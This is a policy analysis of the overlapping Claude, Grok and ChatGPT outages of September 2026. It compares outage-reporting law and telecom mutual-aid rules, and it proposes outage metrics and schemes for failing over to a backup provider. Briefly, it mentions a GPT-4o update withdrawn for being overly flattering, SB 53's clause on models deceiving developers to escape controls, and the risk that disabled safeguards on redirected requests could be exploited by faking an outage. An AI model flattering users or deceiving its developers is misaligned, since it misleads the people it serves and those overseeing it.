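Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had a fault from 12:37 to 12:56 UTC, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. At 13:26 Anthropic posted that it was investigating errors on three other models, and by 13:50 it had listed seven. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's log, shows two models still failing at 15:25.

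Grok, SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) chatbot, failed at almost the same time. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex failed more than an hour later.

| | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, according to the company | 13:23 | 13:30 | 14:43 |
| End, according to the company | 16:16 | About 17:07 | Fix at 15:17, incident closed at 16:55 |
| Services | Website, programming interface, Claude Code, Cowork | Web, mobile apps, programming interface, Grok on X | 15 ChatGPT components, four Codex components |
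| Stated cause | "Infrastructure issue" | Outage at a computing centre in Memphis | "Routing error" |

The causes listed in the table come mainly from statements to journalists and a post on X. OpenAI's incident notice gives no cause, but it warns some Codex users that they may have to pair their phones again.

How long all three services were down together depends on when ChatGPT recovered. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) puts the overlap at 93 minutes, which matches the time from ChatGPT's first errors to Claude's recovery. But *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it fixed the routing error at about 15:17. If that fix restored service to everyone, the overlap was 34 minutes. The true figure may lie in between, since *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (Pulsetic, 2026)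 reports that OpenAI announced a mitigation at 15:50 and monitored the recovery for another hour. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the share of requests that failed in each minute.

Google's Gemini may have been a fourth case. Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, cites third-party monitoring that found more failures than usual in Gemini's API between about 14:45 and 15:15. Google posted no incident, so a system that relies on companies to declare their own outages would have recorded none for Gemini that day.

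### The search for a shared cause

The most likely link is between the Claude and Grok outages. SpaceXAI's apology for the Memphis outage, quoted in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), included its "impacted compute partners" but did not name them. Anthropic is a very large partner. According to a SpaceX securities filing quoted by Willison (2026), it pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at the company's Colossus and Colossus II sites. Anthropic told Gizmodo that an infrastructure issue had caused a partial outage, but did not say whose infrastructure.

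The order of events doesn't settle the matter. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure but lists Claude's start time as seven minutes earlier. Android Authority reported that users had been complaining about Grok since about 13:00, so both official start times may be late. Most of the affected Claude models also recovered well before Grok did. That would be odd if those models had depended entirely on Memphis, but Anthropic rents chips from several companies and could have moved the work elsewhere.

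The evidence for a link with ChatGPT is much weaker. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that some people suggested users locked out of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. A surge might expose a routing fault, but OpenAI did not mention a surge. Gemini's reported failures fell almost exactly within the 34 minutes before OpenAI's fix, which fits the idea that ChatGPT's users moved on to Gemini but would also fit a fault in some service that OpenAI and Google both use.

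According to early rumours, Microsoft's Azure cloud caused the outage. Notebookcheck found no incident for the suspected region in Microsoft's official history, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that without clear causes, customers cannot judge how likely such a failure is to recur. A hospital that buys both Claude and Grok in case one fails needs to know whether a failure at one building in Memphis can disable both.

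### What user complaints can measure

Because providers release so little data, researchers count user complaints. The network-testing company Ookla studied 3.72 million US reports to its website Downdetector between January 1, 2025 and April 16, 2026. It counted "high-signal disruption days", on which a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), the total number of these days for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, and ChatGPT for two.

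The increase partly reflects Claude's growth. Ookla took the median over the whole period, and Claude had almost no reports in early 2025. If a service gets 50 reports a day for most of the period and its audience then grows twelvefold, it will get 600 reports a day with no change in reliability, and every day will count as a disruption. The same method makes ChatGPT look more reliable, because its higher median raises the threshold for a disruption day. In Ookla's figures, ChatGPT also had four of the five days with the most reports for any AI app, with about 68,000 on the worst.

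The number of reports nearly tripled between February and March 2026, and Claude's audience is unlikely to have tripled in a month, so Claude probably did become less reliable. But without figures for users or requests, the study cannot separate the effect of lower reliability from that of a larger audience. It also covers only the US and, as nocode.tech points out, does not measure uptime or how long outages last.

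The number of complaints about an outage mostly reflects the size of the service's audience, and it varies with where people complain. On September 3, Downdetector reports peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT, about 1,400 for Claude and about 1,200 for Grok, while Pulsetic's own count for OpenAI peaked at 11 an hour. ChatGPT had about 25 times as many Downdetector reports as Claude, though OpenAI's fix took 34 minutes and Claude was impaired for almost three hours.

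Complaints are more useful as an alarm. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* dates the first signs of ChatGPT's failure to 14:42, 16 minutes before OpenAI's first notice. OpenAI acknowledged an August outage 39 minutes after reports began, by which time the disruption users reported had ended.

Providers' uptime percentages depend on what each company includes. In early September, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's availability over the previous 90 days as 99.64 percent, equivalent to almost eight hours of downtime. Anthropic's figure for its Claude website was 99.4 percent, or about 13 hours. OpenAI listed Codex at 100 percent, although it had reported errors in four Codex components the day before. OpenAI warns in *Users may experience elevated error rate in Codex* (2026) that its availability figures combine all tiers, models and types of error, and that availability may differ for individual customers.

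### The FCC's clock and threshold

If Part 4 had applied to all three companies, and each had discovered its outage when it posted or recorded the first problem, Anthropic would have had to notify the FCC by 15:26 and SpaceXAI by 15:30, while both services were still failing. OpenAI posted its notice at 14:58, so its deadline would have been 16:58, three minutes after it closed the incident. All three would have had to file a fuller report by September 6 and a sworn final report by October 3.

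Under the two-hour deadline, officials would therefore have had some warning about Claude and Grok but possibly none about ChatGPT, the most widely used of the three. ChatGPT's outage might not have been reportable at all, since by OpenAI's account it lasted only four minutes longer than the FCC's 30-minute minimum.

An outage at a large AI service would easily exceed the FCC's threshold of 900,000 user-minutes. If 100 million users lose service for half an hour, the loss is 3 billion user-minutes, more than 3,000 times the threshold. ChatGPT's September outage lasted 34 minutes. If it affected just 8 million people, 1 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025, the loss was still 272 million user-minutes, about 300 times the threshold.

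The reporting threshold cannot separate large outages from small ones, because almost every outage passes it. OpenAI listed 36 incidents in July 2026 and 19 in August. Nearly all of those that lasted half an hour would have been reportable, since a half-hour outage needs to affect only 30,000 people to qualify.

The FCC could raise the threshold a thousandfold, to 900 million user-minutes, so that a half-hour outage would count only if it affected at least 30 million people. This would reduce the number of reports but exempt some of the most important outages. A specialist provider with 200,000 users, all of them hospital staff, could be down for three days without having to report it. Counting user-minutes also gives each minute of an outage the same weight whether the user is a student writing an essay or a dispatcher reading a map.

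### Failed requests, critical users and lost tasks

A provider could report failed requests instead of affected users. The FCC's rule on blocked calls is a precedent. Providers already log errors, but a raw count can overstate or understate an outage's impact.

The number of failures in a provider's log can overstate or understate how many requests users lost in an outage. Suppose a service normally receives 1 million requests an hour, and 400,000 of them fail during an outage. If customers' software retries each failed request three times without success, the log contains 1.6 million failures, four times the number of requests people lost. If half the users give up before trying, the service receives only 500,000 requests. At the same 40 percent failure rate and without retries, the log contains 200,000 failures and omits the 500,000 requests that nobody sent.

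Comparing completed requests with the number expected for that hour avoids both errors:

shortfall = (expected completions − actual completions) / expected completions.

The service normally completes 990,000 requests. With the retries, it completes 600,000, a shortfall of 39 percent. When half the users give up, it completes 300,000, a shortfall of 70 percent. This measure misses rejected requests when a service still meets its usual total. If a rival fails and demand doubles, for example, the service might complete its normal 990,000 requests and reject another million. Providers should therefore report both the shortfall and the share of distinct requests that failed.

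Counting critical users is better for emergency response. Under a narrow reservation scheme, hospitals, dispatch centres and emergency offices would register particular uses of AI to get priority, so the provider would know which accounts to check when service failed. It could warn those users and the agency that kept the register, even if only three accounts had lost service. The FCC's special rules for 911 centres and for users at levels 1 and 2 of Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) work on a similar principle.

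The register would miss some critical users, because many use a model through another company's software. A hospital may not know which model its records system uses, and the model's provider may see only the software company's account. The software company would have to pass the warning on to the hospital.

The share of tasks lost matters most for agents. Tauschek notes that when a request fails, an agent may lose minutes of work and leave changes half finished. Suppose a task takes 50 requests, each request fails independently with a probability of 2 percent, and the agent cannot retry. The chance that the whole task succeeds is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent. A provider could therefore accurately report that 98 percent of requests succeeded even though nearly two-thirds of such tasks failed.

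Retries help if failures are independent. With one retry per failed request, about 98 percent of tasks would then succeed. In a real outage, however, a request that fails is likely to fail again ten seconds later. A report could reasonably count a task as lost if it was running at any point during the outage and did not finish within, say, twice its usual time. OpenAI can measure this for Codex, and Anthropic for Claude Code. For agents that other companies build, providers would see only the separate requests, so they would need samples from customers.

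| Measure | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User-minutes | Rough scale of an outage | Large services pass any ordinary threshold at once |
| Completed and failed requests | Deciding when a general report is due | Says little about who needed the answers |
| Registered critical uses | Warning emergency users quickly | Depends on a complete register |
| Tasks lost | Explaining the damage afterwards | Providers cannot see all tasks |

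These measures suit different stages of reporting. A provider could have to warn registered users within 30 minutes, the same limit that carriers have for warning a 911 centre. A general report could be due if, for half an hour, completions fell 10 percent below the expected level or 10 percent of distinct requests failed. Estimates of lost tasks can wait for the final report. The 10 percent thresholds would need testing against providers' logs. Outsiders cannot tell whether the September outages would have met them, because "elevated errors" could mean that 3 percent of requests failed or 60 percent.

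### When the model still answers

Part 4 tests whether people can make and keep a connection, which works for telephones because a connected call lets two people talk. But an AI service can accept every request, answer quickly and still be useless to some of its users.

In August 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse without causing an outage. According to the newsletter Frontier Foundry, one fault sent short requests to servers set up for very long ones and at first affected 0.8 percent of requests. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and found that the new version was too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, that it had withdrawn the update worldwide. A test of whether the service was responding would not have found either problem.

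Regular test questions would catch some of these failures. Suppose a provider asks a model 1,000 questions every hour and it normally gets 90 percent right. Chance alone will typically move the score by about one percentage point, so a fall to 85 percent would be a clear warning. A fault that ruined 0.8 percent of answers would lower the score by only 0.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance variation. Detecting it reliably would take about 16,000 questions. Testing each group of servers separately would take fewer, since a fault confined to one group would show up clearly in that group's score.

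Providers need to test for refusals separately. If a provider tightened its safeguards after finding that people were asking its model about poisons, the new filter might also block a poison-control centre's questions about overdoses. The centre would have lost the service, but the status page would show no problem because every request would still get a prompt reply. After any change to their safeguards, providers could run a few sample requests for each registered use and tell the affected users if the model began to refuse.

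Providers must be able to change their safeguards quickly, so they could notify the poison-control centre after each change. Keeping the notice private would avoid most of the risk that announcing changes would help people look for ways around the safeguards.

A worse answer is harder to define in general. Some users presumably liked the flattering GPT-4o, and a new version may write better code but worse Spanish. Regulators would be poor judges of such trade-offs. A reporting duty should therefore cover measurable declines on tests that the critical users have chosen, and leave other changes in quality to the market.

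It is easier to define when switching to another model counts as an outage. During its outage, Grok showed some users a message saying that the model was unavailable and asking them to try another, which was annoying but accurate. If a provider silently sends a hospital's requests to a weaker model, that should count as an outage of the model the hospital tested, even if every request gets an answer. For planned replacements, providers should give advance notice instead. A government order can also remove a working model, as happened to two of Anthropic's in June 2026, so outage reports should separate faults, planned changes and government orders.

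### What current law requires

Existing incident laws mostly deal with serious harm or intrusion. The EU's rules for cloud services are the main exception.

| Law | Event that triggers a report | First deadline | Covers an ordinary outage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | No |
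| EU AI Act | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Only if it causes serious harm |
| EU's NIS2 Directive | Significant incident, including loss of service | 24 hours | Yes, if the service is within its scope |
| US cyber-incident law (CIRCIA) | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours | No, unless an attack caused it |

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Reportable incidents include theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if it leads to death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives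 its developer to escape controls. An outage alone meets none of these definitions.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its purpose is similar, but its reporting deadline is shorter and runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. On the known facts, neither state's law would have required a report about September 3.

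The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. This duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. A serious incident can involve death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. Almost any outage that ends is reversible, so the infrastructure criterion excludes most outages. An outage could still qualify if it disabled a dispatch system and led to a death.

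The Act's voluntary Code of Practice sets more exact deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The report must include the chain of events and the root cause. When the institute compared companies in late 2025, it found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though they may have had internal ones.

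The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure, with deadlines of 2, 10 or 15 days. The duty was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027. A general chatbot is not usually a high-risk system.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, comes closest to the FCC's approach. Companies must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. A 2024 regulation sets thresholds for cloud services, which apply even when the cause is an ordinary fault. A company must report if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It must also report if availability is limited for more than an hour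 for over 5 percent of the service's EU users or over 1 million of them, whichever is smaller.

NIS2's percentage threshold solves part of the problem with user-minutes. A service with 200,000 EU users reaches the threshold when just over 10,000 are affected, while the 1 million figure applies to any service with more than 20 million EU users. But for the largest services, 1 million is again a small share of users.

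Claude and Grok were impaired for long enough on September 3 to meet the NIS2 threshold, if enough Europeans lost service. ChatGPT would not meet it if everyone recovered with the fix at 15:17, but it might if many users still had errors an hour after the problems began. It is also unclear whether a chatbot counts as a cloud computing service. NIS2 defines this as remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources, and its preamble includes software sold as a service. The definition seems to cover an AI model that customers reach through a programming interface, and arguably the chatbot too.

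In the US, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. The proposal covers a substantial loss of service only if someone caused it without lawful authority, for instance by flooding a provider's servers with traffic. It would not cover an outage caused by an engineer's routing error, even if the damage were the same.

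This distinction makes sense for an agency that tracks attackers, but it is less useful to an emergency manager, who needs to know within minutes that a service has failed and may not learn for days whether an attack caused the failure. US law therefore leaves a gap for accidental AI outages, which the other laws' harm tests do not fill.

### Public and confidential reports

The FCC keeps carriers' outage reports confidential, and copying that rule would make AI outages less visible than they are now. Providers already publish the times of their incidents and the services affected, and sometimes the cause. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) attributes a December 2025 outage to a network routing misconfiguration that dropped traffic to the company's servers. Anthropic posted this explanation about an hour after the service recovered. It described a longer outage in September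 2026 only as an "infrastructure issue".

The FCC's rule that published totals must cover at least four providers would also work badly for AI outages. Only three companies confirmed outages on September 3, so unless Google had also reported one, agencies with access to the reports could not have published totals for that day.

When companies say little about an outage, people have to use less reliable accounts. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, for example, uses AI-generated summaries. Its entry *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) treats the September failures as an incident that harmed users by denying them access. A second entry, *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026), apparently describes the same outage but dates it to June 3, 2024, and suggests a link to Azure. Anyone counting outages from this list would count one event twice,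 once in the wrong year.

The case for secrecy is stronger for some details. A map of which models depend on which buildings would help an attacker choose a target, and a list of hospitals' registered uses would also be sensitive. Providers may also be more candid about their mistakes in a report that competitors cannot read. SB 53 reflects this reasoning by exempting incident reports from California's public-records law and having the state publish anonymous summaries from 2027.

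Publication could also encourage providers to define outages narrowly to avoid bad press for having the worst uptime. Codex's 100 percent uptime figure shows how much discretion the definitions allow. A regulator could reduce this incentive by setting the definitions itself and requiring a sworn confidential report with the underlying request counts, which it could compare with the public figures.

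The best approach is to publish the length of an outage, the models and services affected, the share of requests that failed and the general cause within 30 days. The regulator would keep server locations, security weaknesses and the names of critical users confidential. Customers also need to know if two providers failed because of the same supplier, and the regulator could confirm this without identifying the building involved. In the Memphis case, secrecy would have protected little, because SpaceXAI had already named the city and SpaceX's filing had disclosed Anthropic's lease.

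### One failure, several reports

A single fault can produce several reports. Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026) shows that Cursor, a coding tool that uses Claude, logged the September failure as its own major incident, starting at 14:17, 51 minutes after Anthropic's first notice. Duke IT's *AI* (2026) shows that Duke University posted the OpenAI outage on its own status page. These notices helped local users, but a regulator that added them up would overstate the damage. Suppose a data centre failure cuts off 10 million users of a model, 2 million of whom use it through a coding tool. If the cloud host, the model's provider and the tool's maker all report their affected users, the total is 22 million.

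Asking only the provider to report would avoid the double count, but the cause could go unreported. In June 2025, a faulty policy update made many of Google Cloud's programming interfaces return errors for about three hours. Cloudflare then lost several services, including its own AI service, because they relied on storage that had failed in the same incident. Tauschek's account suggests that Cloudflare knew which of its customers had trouble, but only Google could explain the original fault. Such faults can spread widely. Ookla recorded more than 315,000 US complaints about an AWS failure in October 2025, several times as many as on ChatGPT's worst day (IEEE ComSoc, *Ookla*, 2026).

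The cloud host and the AI provider should therefore each file a report. The host would explain the fault, the capacity lost and the time of repair. It would also give each affected AI provider an incident number to attach to its report on failed requests and critical users. The regulator could then connect the reports and count each user once. SpaceXAI would file both reports under one number, as the host for Memphis and as the provider for Grok.

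Companies such as Cursor that only build on someone else's model could normally skip the report, much as phone companies without their own networks now skip the daily disaster reports. But those that serve registered critical users should still file it, because a hospital's software supplier may be the only company that knows the hospital is affected.

An attack that took down an AI service could also require duplicate reports under overlapping laws: CIRCIA, NIS2 and, if it caused serious harm, the AI Act. CIRCIA lets a company skip its report to CISA if it has already given substantially similar information to another federal agency that has an agreement to share it. The European Commission proposed a single entry point for several kinds of incident report in November 2025. A new US outage rule could use the same form as CIRCIA and let the provider add the cause later, so that its engineers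 would not have to determine during the first hour whether an attack or a mistake caused the outage.

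## Mutual aid between carriers and backup between AI providers

Even after officials receive an outage report, customers need a substitute until engineers restore service. Under the Mandatory Disaster Response Initiative (MDRI), mobile carriers in a disaster area must, within limits, serve one another's customers and share equipment. AI providers have no such duty, but a customer can buy access to a second provider's model and switch to it.

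### What carriers owe one another

A roaming phone connects to a rival carrier's base station, and the rival checks with the phone's own carrier that the customer is genuine. The MDRI rule, in the eCFR, requires "reasonable" roaming when a carrier's network has stopped working and the carrier has taken all appropriate steps to restore it. The rival may refuse if roaming is not technically feasible or would harm service to its own customers. The FCC declined to define technical feasibility in advance because it depends on the circumstances of each disaster. A carrier with crowded base stations therefore has wide discretion to refuse.

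Carriers must also have mutual aid agreements for sharing physical assets, which might include generators or portable base stations. A carrier may meet its own network's needs first. The other three duties are to take reasonable measures to help local governments prepare, to help customers prepare, and to keep the public informed about repairs.

Carriers do most of the work of mutual aid before a disaster. Each carrier must have a roaming agreement with every carrier it might foreseeably help or ask for help, and must test roaming with them every year. The FCC's *Resilient Networks* (2023) explains that roaming is foreseeable wherever two carriers' coverage areas overlap. The industry also agreed to keep a contact database so that people don't have to search for the right engineer during a disaster. A public-safety association wants the database to be available at all times, because 911 centres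 may also need to contact carriers when there is no disaster.

Any one of three events activates the MDRI:

- an authorised body, such as FEMA, activates Emergency Support Function 2 (ESF-2), the team of federal agencies that helps restore communications
- the FCC activates its disaster reporting system, DIRS
- the FCC grants a request from a state that has declared an emergency, opened its emergency operations centre or activated mutual aid.

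The Congressional Research Service describes the first two conditions as both being required, but the rule lists them as alternatives. The FCC's *The Federal Communications Commission Activates the Disaster Information Reporting System* (2026), a notice for Winter Storm Fern, activated the MDRI in parts of eight states as a result of the DIRS activation. A software fault unrelated to a disaster would not normally meet any of the three conditions, however many phones it disconnected.

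### From a voluntary framework to a rule

After Superstorm Sandy in 2012, the FCC proposed requiring carriers to disclose how many of their cell sites were working during major emergencies. The industry, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, offered a voluntary framework instead, which the FCC accepted in 2016. It included the same five kinds of commitment as the later rule, along with the contact database.

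The framework had some effect even without its formal trigger. ESF-2 was not activated during the 2016 Louisiana floods, but several signatories told the FCC that they had still honoured their roaming and mutual aid agreements. This is the carriers' own account, and it does not show how many customers roamed.

After Hurricane Ida, winter storms in Texas and wildfires in New Mexico, the FCC (2022) used the framework as the starting point for a mandatory rule. The rule covers every mobile carrier that runs its own network, including small companies that had never signed the framework. Large carriers supported the change. NTCA, which represents rural carriers, argued that its members lacked the staff and would serve customers better by repairing their own networks. The FCC replied that carriers could do most of the work before a disaster.

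Preparing took longer than the FCC had expected. It had estimated 200 hours of work per carrier, but Southern Linc, a regional carrier, reported that each possible roaming partner took its engineers dozens of hours. Rural carriers also feared that large companies would negotiate with them last. In 2023 the FCC gave everyone until May 1, 2024. This was less time than the carriers had requested, but the FCC wanted the agreements ready for the 2024 hurricanes and wildfires.

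The MDRI is an FCC rule that Congress has not written into law, so the FCC could repeal it. In April 2025 the agency began a review called "Delete, Delete, Delete" to find rules it could remove. The MDRI has remained in force so far, and the FCC used it for Winter Storm Fern in January 2026.

### Hurricane Helene

The FCC activated the Mandatory Disaster Response Initiative (MDRI) for Hurricane Helene at Florida's request on September 25, 2024, the day before landfall. The activation covered selected counties in four states, and the FCC added more counties two days later, including some in Tennessee and Virginia. The Congressional Research Service's *Restoration of Cell Phone Services* (2024) reports that carriers enabled roaming "in some areas". Blocked roads, cut fibre lines and power failures delayed repairs.

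Roaming could do little in western North Carolina because most networks failed together. About 75 percent of the affected region's cell sites went out of service, according to Carolina Journal's *Helene drives push for stronger emergency communications*. Many organisations that subscribed to different mobile carriers thought they had a backup, then discovered that those carriers often shared a fibre backbone. Roaming gives a customer access to another carrier's base station, but that station also needs power and a working line to the rest of the network.

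The state's 911 centres had a different kind of mutual aid, which seems to have worked better. Each centre must arrange in advance for a partner to take its calls if it is overloaded or cut off. According to *Helene Response* (Hemphill, 2024), McDowell County's calls went to Johnston County. A centre in Catawba County handled more than 6,000 calls over about five days, including some for its neighbours. Before the storm, staff had added more backup routes so that calls could reach centres outside its expected path.

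The North Carolina 911 Board's *Hurricane Helene, September 2024 After Action Report* (2025) claims that no 911 call went unanswered as long as the caller could get a dial tone. This leaves out everyone whose phone had no signal, and the board was reviewing its own work. Still, a prearranged partner kept many calls from failing after they had reached the network.

The partner centres had more trouble passing the details of each call back to the county that would send the ambulance. Many tried the statewide police radio system. It stayed on the air, and early in the response it was the only link to some ground crews, but at times the volume of messages made it almost unusable. Staff turned to shared databases, chat software and mobile phones.

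It is unclear how much the MDRI itself contributed. The FCC can require carriers to report on the timing, duration and effectiveness of their aid, but it presumes the reports are confidential. As of December 2025, it had published no assessment of the scheme. Counts of the customers who roamed and the requests carriers refused would make the scheme much easier to judge.

### The National Coordinating Center for Communications

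Carriers also need a place to coordinate repairs. A carrier may be unable to reach a damaged exchange until a crew clears the road, and that crew may be waiting for the electricity company to make a fallen line safe. The National Coordinating Center for Communications, which opened in 1984 and is now part of CISA, brings carriers and federal agencies together to share information about damage, pass on requests for fuel and access, and work out which repair should go first when important users' needs conflict. It is also the communications industry's information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which companies exchange warnings about threats.

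The center's condition in 2026 is hard to establish, but the agency it belongs to is weaker. ASIS International's *CISA’s Effectiveness Erodes* relays a report that CISA laid off almost all the staff of its Stakeholder Engagement Division, which handled partnerships with companies. DHS had already halted the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a forum where officials and industry shared information and drafted recommendations. DHS promised to reinstate it, but industry officials had seen no plan by June 2025, according to Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025).

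An acting director of CISA, defending the cuts, said that the agency was still coordinating with all of the roughly two dozen ISACs, Cybersecurity Dive reported. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, the agency had also chosen about 100 vital infrastructure companies for such talks. But those talks are about preventing attacks, and an agency can hold them without enough experienced staff to coordinate repairs at night. Adding AI providers to the center would be simple in principle, but it would give more work to an agency that has been losing the people who do it.

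### Why roaming failed in Canada's Rogers outage

On July 8, 2022, Rogers, one of Canada's largest carriers, lost its mobile, home phone and internet services for about a day. The outage affected more than 12 million customers and caused debit payments to fail across the country. During an upgrade, Rogers staff had removed a filter that limited the routing information reaching the core of the network. Without it, routing information flooded the core routers, and they stopped working.

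Rogers's rivals Bell and Telus offered to help. Rogers later told Canada's telecoms regulator that it could not transfer its customers to their networks because it had lost access to parts of its own core network, including its central user database. A rival must check that database before it accepts a roaming phone. Rogers also doubted that any rival could have absorbed the sudden traffic of more than 10 million mobile customers.

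Many 911 calls also failed because Rogers's towers were still transmitting. A phone that cannot find its own carrier's signal will try any available network for an emergency call, but many phones stayed connected to Rogers's network, which could not complete the call.

The industry minister gave the carriers 60 days to agree on a response, and in September 2022 they announced an agreement on emergency roaming, mutual assistance and communication with the public. The agreement spares them from negotiating terms during an outage, but it cannot restore access to a customer database or create spare capacity on a rival's network. Rogers separately said it would split its mobile and internet cores so that one fault would be less likely to disable both.

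### Sending a failed request to another AI provider

Suppose a hospital uses provider A's model to summarise patients' records for its emergency department, and A's service starts to return errors. The hospital's software could send the same requests to provider B. If the hospital already has its own account with B, this avoids the problem with Rogers's database, because B can identify the hospital without A's help. If A had to forward the requests, a fault in A's login system could disable the backup as well.

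The hospital first has to decide that A has failed. Switching after one error would be hasty, but waiting for A's status page could take half an hour. A reasonable rule might be to switch after several errors within a minute, or when answers take too long. The rule must cover slow and partial failures, or the hospital's requests could get stuck like the 911 calls on Rogers's network.

#### Customer data

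B then receives the patient's records. US health privacy law generally requires a hospital to have a suitable contract with any company that handles such data on its behalf, so the hospital must sign one with B before the outage. It must also check how long B keeps requests and where B processes them. A provider that forwarded requests to a rival without its customer's consent could break its contract with that customer, even if the patient benefited.

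Some of the data may be stored only with A. If the hospital has uploaded its treatment guidelines to A's file storage, B will not be able to retrieve them from a request that merely refers to them. The hospital needs its own current copy, and any agent that relies on a record of earlier work stored by A needs a current copy of that record.

#### Prompts and tools

A prompt written for one model may work poorly on another. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues measured how models responded to changes in a prompt's layout, such as spacing and punctuation. These changes moved one model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points, and how well a layout worked on one model only weakly predicted how well it worked on another. Those models are now old, and current ones probably handle such changes better. The experiment also did not test what happens when a hospital changes provider in an emergency.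 Still, the results are a good reason to write and test a separate prompt for the backup.

Switching is harder when the model uses tools. The hospital's software may let the model look up laboratory results by producing a command in a fixed format, and B may use a different format. Gateway services that offer many companies' models through one interface can translate the commands and switch automatically when a request fails, but they cannot guarantee that B's model will choose the right tool. The gateway can also fail, which would cut off access to both models.

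If A went down after its agent ordered two units of blood but before the agent recorded the order, B's agent might order two more. The hospital's ordering system can prevent this by giving each order a unique number and rejecting duplicates. When A returns, its agent also needs a record of what B's agent did. North Carolina's partner 911 centres had the same problem with call details.

#### Different answers and different safeguards

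A telephone call is the same conversation on either carrier's network, but two AI models may summarize the same patient record differently, and one may leave out an allergy. Their safeguards also differ, so B's model might refuse a question that A's model answers. B should therefore approve the hospital's uses in advance, as it would for a regular customer. If B instead turned off its safeguards for all redirected requests, an attacker could cause or fake an outage at A to get around them.

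Carriers test roaming once a year, but AI backups need more frequent tests. The hospital should test B's model on its own cases whenever either provider changes its model or safeguards, and send B a small share of its routine requests between tests. Doctors should also be able to see which model produced a summary.

A simpler option is to get the same model from another host. Amazon's cloud, for instance, sells access to Anthropic's models, so a customer could switch to Amazon when Anthropic's own service fails. The answers should be much closer to what the hospital has tested, although the tools and limits may differ. This protects against a fault in Anthropic's login system or servers, but not against a fault in the model itself or a government order to withdraw it everywhere.

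Providers could also lend one another computing capacity, the nearest equivalent to carriers sharing generators and portable base stations. A provider with an outage would run its own model on a competitor's hardware, so its customers would keep the same behaviour and safeguards. Anthropic already rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, a competitor. But the provider would have to copy its model to the competitor's machines, protect it strongly against theft, and adapt its software to the chips there. Doing this for the first time during an outage could take longer than fixing the original fault.

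### Spare capacity

The backup provider also needs spare capacity for the extra requests. Suppose providers A and B each normally use 95 percent of their capacity, and A fails completely. B's new load depends on A's size and on the share of A's requests that move to B.

| A's size relative to B | B's load if all of A's requests move | B's load if 2% of them move |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 143% | 96.0% |
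| The same size | 190% | 96.9% |
| Five times as large | 570% | 104.5% |

Providers running this close to their limits therefore cannot back up all of each other's traffic. Even the traffic of a provider half B's size would overload B. Redirecting only registered emergency uses is realistic between providers of similar size, but a small provider would struggle to back up a much larger one.

In the last case, B could still serve all the emergency requests by putting them first. They would take 9.5 percent of its capacity, and about 5 percent of its own customers' requests would fail. The MDRI would not require a carrier to accept those failures, because a carrier may refuse roaming that harms its own subscribers. An AI scheme with the same exception would be weakest during the largest outages. A better scheme would set a fixed limit on the capacity that B must give up and divide a large provider's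 emergency users among several backups.

The Congressional Research Service notes that a carrier may invest less in its own network if it can count on using a rival's network in a disaster. AI providers could likewise invest less in their own systems if backup were free. A provider that fails should therefore pay the backup provider's normal price for the redirected requests, perhaps with a surcharge for frequent use.

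### Failures that coincide

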